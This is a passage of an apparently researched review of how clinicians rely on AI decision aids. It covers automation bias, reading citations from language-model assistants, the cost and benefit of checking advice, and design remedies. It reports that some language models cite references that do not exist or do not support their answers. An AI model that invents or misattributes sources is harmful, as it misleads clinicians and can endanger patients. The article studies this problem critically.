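This patient's doctor couldn't decide what to do just by requiring robust data, because the good external validation supported relying on the model and the unsuitable training data counted against it. The doctor needed to know the model's accuracy in frail patients with kidney disease, which the disclosure did not include.

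Six of the physicians later worked through case K again, thinking aloud in front of a researcher. Five switched from red to blue after seeing the prediction, and four of those five switched back after the warning. In the survey, hardly anyone had switched back. Hussain and colleagues suspect that being observed changed how the physicians behaved. Having to explain a choice may also have made them use information they had only skimmed before. Six physicians are too few to settle this, but the contrast is a reason for caution about interviews in which clinicians describe how they would use such a disclosure.

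### A check that few could describe

The fourth step was to try to reproduce the trial with the model. The physicians read that the developers had taken the records of patients who resembled those in the trial, used the model to estimate how each treatment would have worked, and compared these estimates with the trial's results. A match is some evidence that the model estimates treatment effects correctly and has not merely learned which patients tend to do well.

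In one of the three cases, average confidence rose from 7.2 to 7.6 when the check succeeded and fell to 5.8 when it failed. Treatment choices barely changed, with 27 physicians choosing red before the check, 27 after it succeeded and 26 after it failed. When Hussain and colleagues then asked the physicians to describe the check in their own words, 20 of the 32 were unsure or wrong. That count may be too low, since the accepted answers included "Confirming the ML model was reliable". Seven physicians gave the more specific answer that the check simulated a trial with observational data.

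Doctors can use a result without being able to describe the method behind it, but they can't tell which patients a check applies to unless they know what it involved. The man in case I would not have qualified for the trial, so the patients in the check were unlike him as well. A successful result still raised the model's reliability rating from 4.4 to 4.9. Some increase is reasonable because the check is evidence about the model in general, but it does little to show that the model works for a frail man with kidney disease.

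Several features of the experiment may have strengthened the model's influence. The screen labelled the trial results "Population Level" and the model's predictions "Patient Level", which made the predictions look specific to this man even when the model had not learned from anyone like him. The drugs had no names, so the physicians could not draw on experience with them. An oncologist who has used a drug for years has another reason to resist a prediction. The physicians were all 40 or younger and rated their comfort with machine learning at 2.2 out of 5. They took part in early 2023, when few doctors had used AI at work.

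Hussain and colleagues describe the results as consistent with automation bias. Case K fits that description best, but the cases had no right answer, so the study cannot show that staying with blue was a mistake. It does show that a physician can read that a model's training data included no patients like theirs, rate the model as less reliable, and still follow it. Hussain and colleagues conclude that regulators should screen models beforehand and that software should warn doctors when a patient falls outside the training data, so that doctors do not have to appraise each model themselves.

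### An assistant that cites its sources

Doctors can't inspect a model's training data, but they can read a cited passage, and many find this reassuring. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, American and Dutch physicians described checking a language model's references as one way to make sure an answer was sound.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured what happens when doctors do read the passages. The same German group ran the 2023 melanoma experiment. Their assistant, CORA, answers dermatology questions from a library of 72 European guidelines and a standard textbook. One language model searches the library and, if it judges the passages insufficient, rewrites the search and tries again, for up to three rounds. A second model, Llama-4 Scout, then receives the ten best passages,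 picks an answer and lists the passages it used.

Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, but no written reasoning for the answer. They marked each passage as supporting the answer or not, and were instructed to judge this separately from whether they thought the answer was correct. Finally, they kept or changed their own answer.

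The 46 physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven of them improved and only one got worse. With CORA's help, they corrected 110 wrong answers, but they also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

This gain is much larger than the one dermatologists got from an image classifier in Küper and colleagues' study. But CORA alone was right in about 87.5% of the decisions, by the paper's counts, so a physician who accepted every answer would have done better still. The physicians' reliance was therefore not yet appropriate by Schemmer and colleagues' strict standard.

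The sources may have contributed little to the gain. Every physician saw both the answer and the passages, so the study could not isolate the effect of the passages. Some physicians might also have corrected themselves on a second look without help. Searching the library raised Llama-4's accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points on questions of this kind, so the model would have given much the same answers without it. The library helped more on questions based on case reports published after the model's training, where it raised accuracy from 51.3% to 62.2%.

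The most important results concern the decisions in which either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both.

| | Physician judged at least one citation supportive | Physician judged no citation supportive |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician first wrong: physician adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong, physician first right: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

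Physicians usually accepted CORA's answer when they found support for it in the sources and usually rejected it when they found none, whether the answer was right or wrong. They were therefore judging answers roughly as the demand for robust data requires. How well this served them depends on how often the sources support right answers and fail to support wrong ones.

### What a supporting citation is worth

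Chanda and colleagues do not calculate likelihood ratios, but readers can calculate them from the study's counts. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions, and the researchers counted an answer as supported if at least two physicians found a supportive citation.

| | CORA right | CORA wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 168 | 24 | 87.5% |
| Supported | 143 | 11 | 92.9% |
| Not supported | 25 | 13 | 65.8% |

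Of the 168 right answers, 143 (85%) had support, and so did 11 of the 24 wrong ones (46%). Dividing 85% by 46% gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 for a supported answer. Answers without support made up 15% of the right ones and 54% of the wrong ones, which gives a ratio of about 0.27.

Before anyone reads the sources, the odds that CORA is right are 7 to 1. Finding support in them raises the odds to 13 to 1, and finding none lowers them to about 2 to 1. Finding no support is therefore more informative, because it cuts the odds to less than a third, while finding support does not quite double them. These estimates are rough because CORA gave only 24 wrong answers. Support could plausibly multiply the odds by between 1.2 and 2.9, and its absence by between 0.16 and 0.46.

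The ratio of 1.9 is better than the ratio of about 1.2 for agreement with the melanoma system when it gave reasons, but well below the ratio of about 4 for the intensive care physicians who compared an extreme dose with their own. It also comes from a vote among three dermatology physicians, whereas a doctor at work usually has only one opinion to rely on.

A single physician's reading seems less informative, at least when the physician and CORA disagree. In the decisions in the earlier table, physicians found support for 121 of 171 right answers (71%) and 23 of 48 wrong ones (48%), so the same calculation gives a ratio of about 1.5. The ratio for finding no support is about 0.56. This is unfortunate, because a doctor who disagrees with CORA needs the sources to decide between the two answers.

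It also casts doubt on the physicians' habit of rejecting CORA's answers when they found no supportive citation. They found none in 75 of these disagreements, and CORA was right in 50 of those. The physicians mostly kept their own answers, which preserved 23 right answers but missed 33 chances to correct a wrong one. Across all the disagreements in the table, they rejected 61 right answers from CORA and abandoned 17 right answers of their own.

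Chanda and colleagues concentrate on the 17, which in a clinic would mean the assistant had turned a good decision into a bad one. Doctors may well consider that worse than the assistant failing to correct a mistake they would have made anyway. But "false reliance", the problem named in the title, was the less common one in this study. A doctor who finds no support for an answer has good reason to look further, but these figures don't justify dismissing it.

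### Did the citations change the doctors' minds?

The experiment doesn't establish that supportive-looking citations caused the fall in resistance from 92% to 35%, because support wasn't randomly assigned. The physicians judged it themselves, after they had seen CORA's answer.

A physician who already found the answer convincing may have marked the passages as supportive because they read them generously, while one who was sure that CORA was wrong had reason to read the same passages strictly. The question's difficulty could also explain the pattern. Someone who knows little about a rare skin disease is more likely to accept a vaguely relevant passage as support and to abandon their own answer.

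Chanda and colleagues tried to limit the problem by reminding physicians above every rating to judge support separately from correctness. That probably helped, but people can't easily set aside their beliefs when judging whether a text proves something. Physicians showed only low to moderate agreement on individual citations, which suggests that the ratings depended on the reader as well as the passage.

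Other evidence makes some causal effect plausible. Chanda and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Ding and colleagues in which citations raised people's trust in a language model's answers even when the citations were chosen at random. The participants were not experts and reported only their trust, but the content of random citations can't explain the increase. Doctors who read the passages might be harder to fool, or might be fooled only by passages on the right topic.

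Chanda and colleagues call a cited passage that is on topic but doesn't support the answer potentially more dangerous than no source at all. For example, an answer about which drug to try first for a skin disease might cite a paragraph that describes how well one drug works but doesn't compare it with the alternatives. Because the paragraph names the right disease and the right drug, a hurried reader could easily take it as support for trying that drug first.

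They also argue that no source could truly have supported CORA's wrong answers, which assumes that the answer key was right. The questions came mostly from public collections of examination questions, and newer guidelines may have replaced the answers to some old ones. Only 23 decisions involved a physician who had been right at first and then found support for a wrong answer, so a few faulty questions could change the percentage noticeably, though probably not enough to remove a gap of 57 points.

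Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would settle whether cited passages lead doctors to accept wrong answers. Researchers would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, passages that only match the topic, passages that contradict them, or no passage. If doctors accepted more wrong answers with a passage that only matched the topic than with no passage, the passage would be the cause.

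The study's setup probably made the citations look better than they would in practice. The researchers used only questions for which the software judged that the search had found enough evidence, which were fewer than half of the original collection. They also highlighted the relevant sentences and hid the names of the sources, so physicians judged the text alone. In a clinic, the name of a respected guideline might reassure them further, and an unfamiliar website might put them off.

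### How often citations hold up

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the situation and the intended action. Readers can often tell from a list of references only whether the sources exist, and sometimes they cannot tell even that.

Invented sources are mostly a problem for models that write references from memory. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) found that models without web access produced working links only 40% to 70% of the time, while a version of GPT-4 that could search the web did not invent links. *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026) still found that 28% of ChatGPT's citations on urological cancers were non-existent or outdated, and that 83% did not identify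 a specific section of the source. Without a section, a doctor will probably not find the relevant sentence in a 200-page guideline.

Searching does much less to ensure that a real source supports the claim. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models on 800 medical questions, using software to check about 58,000 pairs of statements and cited sources. Depending on the model, the cited sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of answers, and some sources contradicted the answer. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half the answers were not fully supported.

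These two figures for GPT-4o imply that unsupported statements tend to occur in the same answers. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of lacking support, an answer with five statements would be fully supported only 17% of the time (0.7^5), but slightly more than half of the answers were fully supported. A doctor who finds one unsupported statement therefore has reason to distrust the others in the same answer.

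The software that made these comparisons is also imperfect. In the 2024 version of the study, its judgments matched the consensus of three physicians 88% of the time. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may cite more accurately. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' 2026 study still found only 60.6% of CORA's individual citations supportive, although at least one citation supported the answer for 80.2% of the questions. The earlier study measured whether every statement had support, whereas this one measured whether a single answer did.

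Researchers have measured adequacy for the patient the least. This is the check a doctor is better placed to make than any software that sees only the question, because it requires knowing the patient.

Better citations raise clinicians' trust. The urology study compared ChatGPT with UroBot, an assistant that shows the text of the guideline section behind each answer. Thirty urologists preferred UroBot for accuracy, verifiability and trust. UroBot's recommendations were also correct more often (73% against 50%), so the urologists had good reason to trust it more, and the study can't show how much of their preference came from the sources. *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial in cancer care, tested a method that splits an answer into single claims and checks each one. The method increased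 trust, but that doesn't necessarily mean clinicians got better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Satisfied doctors and missing references

*Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, a study by Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026) in *PLOS Digital Health*, compared doctors' satisfaction with AI answers to the quality of the answers' citations. The researchers state that they did not evaluate clinical accuracy, and an answer can be right even if its references are poor. However, in a March 2026 press release with the same title, the Israeli company MedINT said the study had found that satisfaction bore no relation to the answers' factual accuracy or clinical appropriateness.

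In the first stage, five physicians at a hospital in southern Israel each put five real clinical dilemmas to GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and OpenEvidence, and rated the answers knowing which model had written them. In the second, each submitted five new dilemmas and received four answers to each, one from each model and one that a trained researcher had written without AI. The answers all had the same format, and the physicians did not know the source of each one.

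The physicians gave the AI answers a median score of 4 out of 5 in both stages, so knowing that an answer came from AI and having requested it themselves made no detectable difference. They gave the human answers the same overall median but rated them somewhat higher for reliability, new information and clarity.

The references differed far more than the physicians' ratings did. Of the sources that GPT-o1 cited, 65% did not exist, while OpenEvidence invented none, yet the physicians were not more satisfied with OpenEvidence. Across all the AI answers, satisfaction correlated only weakly and inconsistently with the relevance of the sources and the standing of the journals. Ben Shitrit and colleagues see this as a sign of automation bias and conclude that health systems should not depend on physicians to catch such failures.

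The conclusion about satisfaction is sound. A hospital that chose among these models by asking doctors how much they liked the answers would have learned almost nothing about the sources. The suggestion of automation bias is weaker. The questionnaire covered things such as clarity, length and whether the answer saved time, but not the references. The physicians may have judged the answers from their own knowledge, and some answers with invented references may have been good advice. Nobody acted on the answers, because the hospital's ethics board did not allow it. The study is also small, and there is a commercial interest in its results. Several of the researchers work for the sponsor, and MedINT sells a product that it promotes for its human validation and transparent sources.

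Perhaps the physicians didn't open the references. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 lay people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research. The source texts were one click away in the same window. Participants overwhelmingly named these texts as the most useful information, but they used them less when the AI also gave a written explanation. Clinical assistants such as OpenEvidence also combine written explanations with references. People may look at sources even less when they are links to other websites. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which participants opened at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time.

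The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study had to rate every passage before they could continue, but a doctor who gets the same answer between appointments can act on it without opening any of the sources.

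## Experiments on whether clinicians check, and what helps them check well

A doctor who acts on an AI answer without opening its sources may be making a reasonable choice. Checking takes time that another patient could use, and most checks on a good system find nothing wrong. A check is worth making if

chance the advice is wrong × chance the check finds the error × harm avoided > cost of the check

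### When a check pays

To judge whether a check is worthwhile, the harm it prevents and the time it takes have to be in the same unit. In an invented example, acting on wrong advice does as much harm, on average, as losing 100 minutes of staff time, and a 5-minute check finds 90% of errors. If 20% of the advice is wrong, each check prevents harm equivalent to 18 minutes on average (0.2 × 0.9 × 100), so checking is well worthwhile. If only 2% is wrong, the figure is 1.8 minutes, less than the check takes. The harm prevented equals the time spent when about 5.6% of the advice is wrong.

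Greater harm quickly changes the answer. If a wrong chemotherapy dose does 100 times as much harm, the check pays even when only one dose in 1,000 is wrong. A clinician can therefore reasonably check every dose a system recommends and hardly any of the follow-up dates. A check that finds few errors, such as rereading the AI's own reasons, has to be very quick to be worthwhile. (The rule leaves out the harm done when a check leads someone to reject right advice, and it assumes that clinicians act on what they find.)

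Many clinicians look closely only at advice that surprises them, a habit that one of the HIV staff in South Carolina described. The table applies this habit to the 1,000 recommendations used earlier to illustrate Bayes' rule. Of these, 200 are wrong. The reasons look odd for 80 of the wrong recommendations and 80 of the right ones.

| What the clinician checks | Checks | Errors caught | Errors acted on | Time spent |
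|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Only advice that looks odd | 160 | 72 | 128 | 13 hours |
| Everything | 1,000 | 180 | 20 | 83 hours |

Checking odd-looking recommendations takes 11 minutes per error caught, compared with 39 minutes for ordinary-looking ones. But a clinician who checks only the odd-looking ones misses 128 of the 200 errors, including 120 that were never checked. One in seven ordinary-looking recommendations is wrong, which is far above the break-even point for checking, so this clinician should check those too.

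Checking only odd-looking advice makes more sense with a more accurate system. If only 2% of the advice were wrong, and errors looked odd as often as before, 7.5% of the odd-looking advice and 1.3% of the rest would be wrong. The break-even point lies between the two, so this would be the best policy. But clinicians who follow it cannot easily find out which kind of system they have, because they never examine the advice that looks fine. They could find out by checking a few ordinary-looking recommendations at random.

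### Early experiments

In the late 2010s, David Lyell and colleagues in Australia measured checking directly. Medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated electronic system whose alerts were sometimes missing or false. Compared with having no alerts, the students made fewer errors when alerts were correct and more when they were incorrect. They looked up drug information less when they had alerts, and those who made errors had generally checked less.

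In 2021, Susanne Gaube and colleagues gave physicians advice on chest X-rays, some of it wrong. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, note that the wrong advice lowered the physicians' accuracy, and that substantial groups of radiologists and less specialised physicians followed it repeatedly.

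Dratsch and colleagues found a larger effect in a 2023 study, which Sánchez (2026) describes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

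These gaps include both the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones, so they overstate the harm. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than in real screening systems. Still, when the suggestion was wrong, more than half of the very experienced radiologists' ratings were wrong too, even though they could have checked each suggestion against the mammogram in front of them.

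Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study of errors of omission. Ten breast-screening readers in the British health service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Checking only odd-looking advice doesn't protect against this kind of error, because an image without a prompt doesn't look odd.

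### Less trust, but half the wrong advice accepted

Choudhury and colleagues asked 59 nurses and nine physicians to accept or reject an AI's diagnosis and recommendation for 21 invented primary care patients. The researchers had programmed the AI to be wrong in 11 cases. Participants decided, rated their trust in the advice, and then learned whether the AI had been right. They gained 10 points for a good decision and lost 10 for a bad one.

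Participants trusted wrong advice less than correct advice, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but they still accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%). They also rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (16%).

These counts treat 50 missing responses as rejections. Half of the participants had 45 seconds per case, and the page moved on if they hadn't answered. Without the missing responses, participants accepted 374 of 724 wrong recommendations (52%) and rejected 86 of 654 right ones (13%), so counting them as rejections makes little difference.

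Participants did better by using their own judgement than they would have by accepting or rejecting all the advice. They made the right decision in 66% of cases, compared with 48% for accepting everything and 52% for rejecting everything. They accepted right advice about 1.7 times as often as wrong advice, a likelihood ratio similar to that of a supporting citation in the dermatology study of the CORA assistant. Many participants evidently clicked "accept" even when their trust rating was lower.

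Participants in this experiment had no patient to examine or record to open, so they could do little except compare the advice with a short description and their own knowledge. The results therefore do not show that nurses fail to check. They also do not show how often clinicians accept wrong advice in practice. The AI was wrong more than half the time and participants received feedback after every case, which should have made them suspicious, although trust fell clearly in only one of the two sets of cases. The participants came from a paid online panel, and the researchers did not verify their credentials.

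Doctors who accept wrong advice might have made the same mistake without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) provides a way to estimate how often they would have. Thirteen family doctors in the Madrid region held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In 140 of them, the doctor could see an assistant that transcribed the conversation and suggested diagnoses. In the other 120, the assistant still produced suggestions, but the doctor couldn't see them.

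| | Suggestions visible | Suggestions hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations in which the AI's main suggestion was wrong | 51 | 47 |
| Doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion | 29 (57%) | 19 (40%) |

Doctors who did not see the AI's wrong suggestions therefore still matched them quite often. One likely reason is that the assistant worked only from the conversation, so a question the doctor forgot to ask could mislead both. Seeing the suggestions may have made doctors match them more often. The difference after adjustment was 17 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from 3 points lower to 37 points higher, so it could be due to chance.

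Doctors could list up to three diagnoses, and the right one was on the list in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 65% without it. Consultations with the assistant took an average of 35 seconds longer. The benefit seemed to come from the hardest cases, and doctors did slightly worse with the assistant on the easiest ones. Cusacovich and colleagues defined difficulty by how doctors had scored without the assistant. This exaggerates the contrast, because some cases look hard or easy by chance. One of the three researchers works for Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

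### Learning from patients' outcomes

Clinicians can also check a system by watching what happens to their patients. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), two groups of physicians, 105 and 118, treated a series of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physicians chose whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

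The labels were unrelated to how well the drug worked. In one experiment it worked equally well for everyone, and in the other it had no effect on anyone. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each kind of patient from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

| | Drug works | Drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
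| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

Physicians followed the labels when they prescribed and still believed them after 60 patients. In the second experiment, they also thought a useless drug worked.

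Physicians made the AI's labels harder to test by following them. When the drug worked, the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients do without it. Physicians treated about half of the "less sensitive" patients, and their average rating for this group was almost exactly right.

A shortage of comparisons can't explain the whole result. When the drug did nothing, physicians treated about 11 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients and left 19 untreated. The two groups recovered at the same rate, yet physicians rated the drug at 47. Perhaps many of them judged it by how treated patients did and ignored the untreated ones. The ratings for "highly sensitive" patients fit this explanation, since they were close to 70 in both experiments and 70% of treated patients recovered.

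Vinas and colleagues accept that following the labels may have been sensible, because the physicians knew nothing about the disease and could reasonably assume that somebody had tested the classification on more than 60 patients. This is a better defence of their prescribing than of their final ratings, which should have reflected what they saw. The physicians' attitudes to AI and their opinion of this system's reliability, measured only in the first experiment, did not predict how they prescribed.

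In real practice, doctors would usually find it harder to learn whether the AI is right. Patients recover over days or weeks, their illnesses differ, and a doctor can't withhold a promising drug from every second patient as a test. But a hospital can compare outcomes across thousands of patients, and a trial can assign treatment at random.

### Specialists who keep their own answer

Some clinicians rely on AI too little. The dermatologists in the study by Küper and colleagues rarely changed their minds, although they knew the AI was about 80% accurate. They moved only very slightly further towards its rating when it was right than when it was wrong.

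The table shows how often participants changed their answers in that study and in two others where they first answered alone. The left-hand figures cover cases where the participant was initially wrong and the AI was right, and the right-hand figures cover the reverse.

| Study | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Küper and colleagues, skin lesions | 139 of 1,384 (10%) | 82 of 569 (14%) |
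| Roser and colleagues, endoscopy videos | 86 of 240 (36%) | 20 of 70 (29%) |
| Chanda and colleagues, dermatology questions with cited passages | 110 of 171 (64%) | 17 of 48 (35%) |

By this measure, the dermatologists judging skin lesions gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. This is partly because of how the slider was scored. A dermatologist who moved the slider into the middle lost a right answer, but had to move it across the middle to correct a wrong one.

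The endoscopy figures come from *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025). Twenty-two endoscopists looked for early cancer in videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can become malignant. They were only slightly more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was right than when it was wrong. Most of their changes still helped, because the AI was right in 240 of the 310 cases where only the endoscopist or only the AI was right at first. The endoscopists were right in about 74% of assessments with AI and 69% without it. They would have been right in 85% if they had followed every suggestion.

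Roser and colleagues asked endoscopists why they had disregarded the AI. The endoscopists often could give no specific reason and answered that it "did not feel right". This is the simplest form of the "logical sense" test, and it's a poor test if correct advice feels wrong nearly as often as incorrect advice does.

The endoscopists' confidence was no better a guide to their accuracy. It rose by 0.8 points on a ten-point scale when they changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one, and by 1.0 when they changed a right one to a wrong one, although the second figure comes from only 31 changes. When they assessed the videos first with AI and then without it, their confidence fell but their accuracy didn't.

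The three studies differ in several ways, so they can't show why the physicians answering written questions did best. Perhaps a cited passage gave them something new to think about, whereas the endoscopists could only watch the same video again. Choudhury and colleagues suggest that their participants may have differed from Küper's dermatologists because of specialist training and the type of task.

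### Watching clinicians check

Recordings of screens and eye movements can help show whether clinicians checked, which their final answers don't reveal. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested AICare, a system that predicts kidney patients' risk of dying within a year and the risk of premature birth in multiple pregnancies. The participants were 16 clinicians in China, ranging from medical students to chief physicians. AICare's screen shows the patient's risk over time beside the laboratory results, a ranking of the factors behind the prediction and a written summary. Each clinician assessed five cases with AICare and five with an ordinary table of the same patient data.

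Zhu and colleagues had usable screen recordings of nine senior clinicians and three juniors. The seniors inspected individual points on the risk curve an average of 2.1 times, compared with 0.6 for the juniors. The seniors also switched between past trends and current values more often (1.7 times, compared with 0.4).

Zhu and colleagues call the seniors' behaviour "adversarial verification". Some of it probably was verification, since the screen showed the patient's own results. One chief physician noticed that the written summary mentioned digestive disease although the record listed none. But several clinicians found the chart cluttered, so a clinician who kept moving the cursor over it may just have been trying to read it. The three juniors are also too few to represent junior clinicians.

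Clinicians felt more confident with AICare (3.7 out of 5, compared with 3.3), but their accuracy did not clearly improve. Zhu and colleagues could compare accuracy for only eight of them. With AICare, the five senior clinicians got 20 of 25 answers right, up from 14, while the three juniors got 9 of 15, down from 11. Checking may have protected the seniors, but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance.

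Clinicians can also check advice by asking a colleague. In the simulated intensive care unit, Festor and colleagues asked physicians before and after each recommendation whether they wanted a second opinion. Requests rose from 40% before the advice to 57% after an unsafe recommendation, but were 36% after a safe one. Unsafe advice did not lead physicians to look more at the chart or monitor, so asking for help was the main visible way they checked it. In the study's summary, the 92% who rejected unsafe advice include physicians who only asked for a second opinion.

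An explanation can draw attention away from the evidence. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tracked the gaze of 12 ward managers and four nurses at a German hospital as they considered changes an AI suggested to a shift plan. Each participant saw six suggestions with a short reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without. Participants typically spent 24% of their viewing time on the advice when it came with a reason, compared with 19% when it did not, and 64% on the plan, compared with 71%.

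Participants accepted about 4.5 of the six suggestions whether or not they saw reasons, and their confidence barely changed. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the reasons reduced the need to check the plan by eye. That would save effort if the reasons were reliable, but the study did not measure whether participants caught bad suggestions. A manager who doesn't check the plan could miss that a suggestion leaves a night shift without an experienced nurse. Scheduling differs from treating a patient, but a doctor who reads an AI's rationale instead of the chart could miss a problem in the same way.

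### Answering first

The simplest remedy is to have clinicians record their own answer before they see the AI's. That answer can't copy the AI's mistake, so it is useful evidence about whether the advice is right.

In the clearest test, Agudo and colleagues (2024) had lay people judge defendants in invented criminal cases, with AI support that was sometimes wrong. The wrong support lowered their accuracy more when they saw it before making their own judgement than when they saw it afterwards. A doctor's task is different, but seeing an answer too early could influence a doctor in much the same way.

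The studies of dermatologists and endoscopists can't confirm this for clinicians, because Küper's dermatologists all answered first and Roser and colleagues did not report switching separately for those who saw the AI first. Answering first may also make people defend their answer, and the dermatologists kept nearly 90% of their wrong answers when the AI was right. Answering first is therefore most useful where following wrong advice is a bigger danger than ignoring right advice. It is also hard to combine with an assistant that displays suggestions while the patient is still talking, like the one in the Madrid study.

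### Forced reflection and training

Some designs force people to think before they accept advice, for example by making them wait for it or ask for it. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested such designs in 2021 with lay people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. The designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people liked the most effective ones least. The designs helped most among people who enjoy effortful thinking.

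Doctors might respond differently, and an extra step that's bearable in a short experiment could become infuriating after 40 alerts. Reflection also can't supply missing knowledge. Sánchez notes that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as biased thinking does, and that training doctors to avoid biases has had inconsistent results. A pause therefore seems most useful when the clinician can use it to do something, such as repeat a measurement.

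Training clinicians to understand AI may not be enough either. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Half received a language model's ordinary suggestions for six cases, and the rest received suggestions with serious errors planted in three of the six. The second group reasoned less accurately, so the course did not fully protect them from the errors. But the trial can't show whether the course helped, because it included no untrained physicians, who might have done much worse.

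### Showing uncertainty

A system that shows how certain it is could help clinicians decide where to check, because they could use its certainty to estimate the chance that the advice is wrong in the rule for checking. This works only if the system shows less certainty when it is wrong and people understand the display.

Rollwagen and colleagues showed German hospital staff forecasts of how much nursing care patients would need and how many staff would be absent. A shaded band marked the range of likely values, so a wider band meant a less certain forecast, and an information button explained this. Participants scored 0.94 out of 1 when asked which days needed action, but only 0.38 and 0.31 on two questions about which days had the most or least certain forecasts.

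With the bands, participants' confidence in their decisions fell from 5.0 to 3.9 out of 7. Lower confidence is appropriate when a forecast is uncertain, but these participants had often misread where the uncertainty lay. Rollwagen and colleagues cite a skin cancer screening study by Cao and colleagues in which expressing uncertainty as a frequency, such as "8 out of 10", helped people adjust their reliance. A frequency may be easier to use than a band on a graph.

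The AI marked suspicious tissue with a heat map that sometimes stayed on the screen and sometimes flickered, and the flickering served as an accidental sign of uncertainty. The map was stable in 82% of the changes in diagnosis that corrected an endoscopist's mistake, but in only 37.5% of those that made a right diagnosis wrong. Endoscopists might have avoided many of the harmful changes by treating flickering as a reason to look again. Roser and colleagues noticed this pattern afterwards in a small number of changes, so it still needs to be tested on new videos.

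### Showing the record on similar cases

A system could also show how often it has been right for similar patients. In a controlled study of 272 people, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Confidence Scores*) compared five ways of communicating an AI's performance. Showing how the AI had performed on past cases resembling the current one improved people's decisions, especially when the AI was confident but wrong, while stating its overall accuracy did not.

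The article is about physicians, but its abstract calls the 272 people only "participants", so the result is not evidence about clinicians. It does fit the rule for checking, because a system's record on similar cases can show which recommendations to check, whereas its overall accuracy gives the same chance of error for every patient. The participants also made better decisions without reporting that they understood the system better, and Gurney and colleagues suggest that people learn when to rely on a system more through exposure than through explanation.

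Rollwagen and colleagues tried a simpler version, a panel that compared the previous month's forecasts with what had happened. Participants' average confidence recovered partway, from 3.9 to 4.4, though this could be chance. With the panel, they did better on one of the questions about uncertainty and worse on the other. Participants always saw the panel last, so practice could also have affected the results. The panel showed overall recent performance rather than performance on days like the one in question, which may be why it helped so little.

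The physicians choosing a myeloma treatment for a frail man with kidney disease needed this kind of record. To provide it, a hospital would have to record outcomes and decide which past patients count as similar. A broad definition may include patients quite unlike him, while a narrow one may leave only a handful. Even a display showing no similar patients would be useful, because the doctor would know to check.

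## What happens when these systems are used in real care

Clinicians on a busy ward can't give every recommendation the attention that volunteers give to a dozen cases in an experiment. Studies of systems in clinical use show how clinicians respond on the job, and sometimes what happens to their patients. Many of these studies are about sepsis because American hospitals have widely adopted sepsis alerts.

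### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them (7%).

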